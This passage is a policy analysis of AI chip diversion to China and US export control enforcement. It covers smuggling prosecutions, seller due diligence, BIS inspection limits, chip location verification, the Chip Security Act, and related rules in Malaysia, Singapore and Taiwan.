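The case with the clearest outcome involves Hao Global, a small company in Texas. In October 2025 the company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. They admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 H100s from the case as having reached China.

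The largest case concerns servers made by Supermicro, one of Nvidia's main manufacturing partners. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the company, with conspiring to break the export control law, but did not charge Supermicro itself. The indictment describes $2.5 billion of servers that went to a company in Southeast Asia and alleges that most of them continued to China. It gives a firm figure for only part of this flow to China, $510 million in April and May 2025. In November, Grunewald still described the case as alleged.

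Press reports place the buyer in Bangkok. Servers worth $2.5 billion would need more than 100 megawatts, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data center capacity. Anyone who compared the order with the buyer's electricity supply would have had reason to question the sale.

### What sellers must notice

In its May 2025 guidance on diversion, BIS asked sellers to look for warning signs, including a buyer that had never received advanced chips before October 2022, an address that is a private home, and a data center without proof of enough power, cooling and space. The November 2026 rule adds a duty to investigate who owns the customer.

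A seller who sees a warning sign can go ahead with the sale only after resolving it, but sellers can disagree about what counts as a warning sign. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, said that checks on Megaspeed had raised no "red flags", although Megaspeed had no revenue and unclear owners, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026). Many honest start-ups have no revenue, but few of them buy billions of dollars' worth of servers. Unclear ownership is also a serious problem because the law depends on who the ultimate parent is.

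The law gives sellers little incentive to investigate thoroughly. A violation is a crime only if it is willful. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that the seller knew about the violation, but Grunewald and Fist report that it has been reluctant to do so. A seller that investigates thoroughly may therefore lose the sale and learn facts that would make going ahead with it a crime.

### Inspectors and penalties

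After chips are delivered, BIS can make an end-use check, sending an officer to see whether the buyer has them and is using them as approved. Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia in 2025, one of whom covered both Southeast Asia and Australasia. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments limit checks inside China, so BIS has to catch most diversion before the chips arrive there.

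An inspection shows only what is in the building that day. Grunewald and Fist describe a case, reported by The Information, in which a buyer kept its chips in a Malaysian data center for some weeks and then sent them to China. Repeated unannounced visits would make this harder, but six officers cannot make many.

A willful violation of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximum civil fine is about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so BIS could fine the parties to a $120 million sale up to $240 million. BIS can also ban a company from receiving any American exports. The Justice Department says that total export control penalties have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration, but the figure covers every kind of product and may reflect a few very large settlements.

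These penalties do little to deter a shell company, which costs a few thousand dollars to set up and has nothing to lose. The profits are also large compared with BIS's resources. In one deal in Epoch AI's data, servers that the manufacturer priced at about $50 million sold for $103 million. That markup of about $53 million nearly equals the $55 million BIS spent on all export enforcement in 2024.

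Grunewald and Fist suggest rewarding informants with a share of the penalties, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial fraud. This seems well suited to chip diversion, because many people handle a large shipment of servers and any of them could report it. They also recommend that sellers notify BIS whenever a controlled chip is exported, reexported or changes owner. BIS could then see that a company with two employees had bought 100,000 chips from several suppliers, even if each supplier knew only about its own sales.

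### Threats against countries

BIS has threatened to penalize countries that "tolerate evasion" of its November 2026 rule. This could persuade a government to use its own police and customs officers, who far outnumber BIS's, to investigate evasion. But the rule's summary does not define tolerance, and a government that investigates slowly because it has few specialists could look much like one that chooses to ignore evasion.

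On November 20, President Trump promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that put data centers in other countries. He gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Companies should plan around the published rule, which still allows such data centers.

Morales (2026) reports in *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia* that the new license requirement has disrupted smugglers' usual route and that they have already begun to move to Europe. The Commerce Secretary could add a European country to the five, but that would do much more diplomatic damage than adding Thailand did. Southeast Asia will also remain a risk for some time. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data center operators there who had signed Chinese tenants are trying to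 sell their Nvidia chips, and each secondhand sale is another chance for diversion.

### Proving where a chip is

Location verification would let a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China. In the version that researchers discuss most, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random message. The chip signs the message with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

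Maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose the trusted server is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the reply takes 5 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 300,000 × 0.005 ÷ 2, or 750 kilometers away. The nearest part of China is about 2,000 kilometers from Johor, so the chip cannot be there. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 kilometers away, a range that includes much of China. But it may still be in Johor on a slow connection, so the test is inconclusive and the owner would have to repeat it.

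A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a location check but cannot make it arrive sooner. The main technical danger is that someone copies the secret key out of the chip and uses it to reply from a computer in Malaysia while the chip is elsewhere. The method can't locate a chip that never replies, which could be in China, broken or switched off. But if a thousand chips from one buyer stopped replying in the same month, BIS would know which buyer to inspect.

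Location verification, like counting racks, would not show who is using a chip or for what. A B300 in Johor that trains a model for Alibaba would pass both checks, so enforcing the rules on rented computing power would still depend on customer records.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have to require, within a year of enactment, a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether exported chips have been diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), which quotes the bill's text, notes that Commerce could choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits and signals from the chip.

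Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so a dishonest buyer could prepare for them, and that a year is too long. The first objection is stronger, because if Commerce chose announced audits, the law would add little to the checks that have already failed. A year is fairly short for designing and testing a security feature that will run on millions of chips.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but its representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview. Foster has nothing from Nvidia in writing, though in December 2025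 the company announced optional software that lets customers track the location of their own chips. Timing a signed reply takes fairly ordinary technology, but making such a system hard to cheat is more difficult.

In July 2026, supporters moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export control measures to the annual defense bill. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott endorsed the chip bills for the first time on the day of Huang's hearing (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The negotiated text, released on December 8, includes the Chip Security Act, but both chambers still had to vote on it as of December 9 (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026).

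Grunewald and Fist point out that when a sale already requires a license, BIS could make regular proof of the chips' location a condition of that license. BIS would not have to wait for Congress to do this. Since November it has been able to require such proof from the Malaysian company, but not from a Japanese buyer that needs no license.

### Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan

Other governments enforce their own laws, which overlap with the American ones only in part.

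In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export, transship or move through the country any high-performance AI chip of US origin. The trade ministry relied on a catch-all section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires a company to give at least 30 days' notice if it knows or reasonably suspects that someone will misuse an item. Because the permit covers only chips that leave or pass through Malaysia, it does not stop a Malaysian company from selling chips to another Malaysian company or renting them to a Chinese customer. The term "US origin" is also ambiguous. Customs officials could regard a chip made in Taiwan as Taiwanese, although Malaysia clearly meant to include Nvidia's chips.

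The permit does not seem to have stopped servers from reaching China through Malaysia. SemiAnalysis found that the average value of these servers rose sharply in 2026, after the permit took effect.

**Singapore** does not consider itself obliged to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but it prosecutes people who lie to suppliers. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud over servers supplied by Dell and Supermicro that then went to Malaysia. The authorities said the servers were worth about $390 million and might contain Nvidia chips. According to Grunewald, one defendant is the chief executive of Aperia, an early Nvidia cloud partner in the region, and has pleaded not guilty. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

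A Singapore court can try a fraud case without applying American law, but prosecutors must show that the buyer deceived the seller. If the seller knew where the servers were going, there was no deception, and prosecutors would need a different charge.

**Taiwan** could probably do more than either, because its factories build most of the servers. In June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies now need a permit to supply them. The list covers only named companies, so a new front company in Malaysia would not be on it.

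Malaysia and Singapore had acted against diversion before November 2026, but BIS still put them on its list. This may make them less willing to help, since their companies now face the restriction that cooperation was supposed to prevent. BIS could restore the incentive to cooperate by saying what a country must do to get off the list. Malaysia also appears to be reducing its dependence on the United States. Techkoll reported on December 9 that Malaysia is building two separate national AI systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese. Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil have the same reason to look for a second supplier, although Chinese manufacturers still have few chips to spare.
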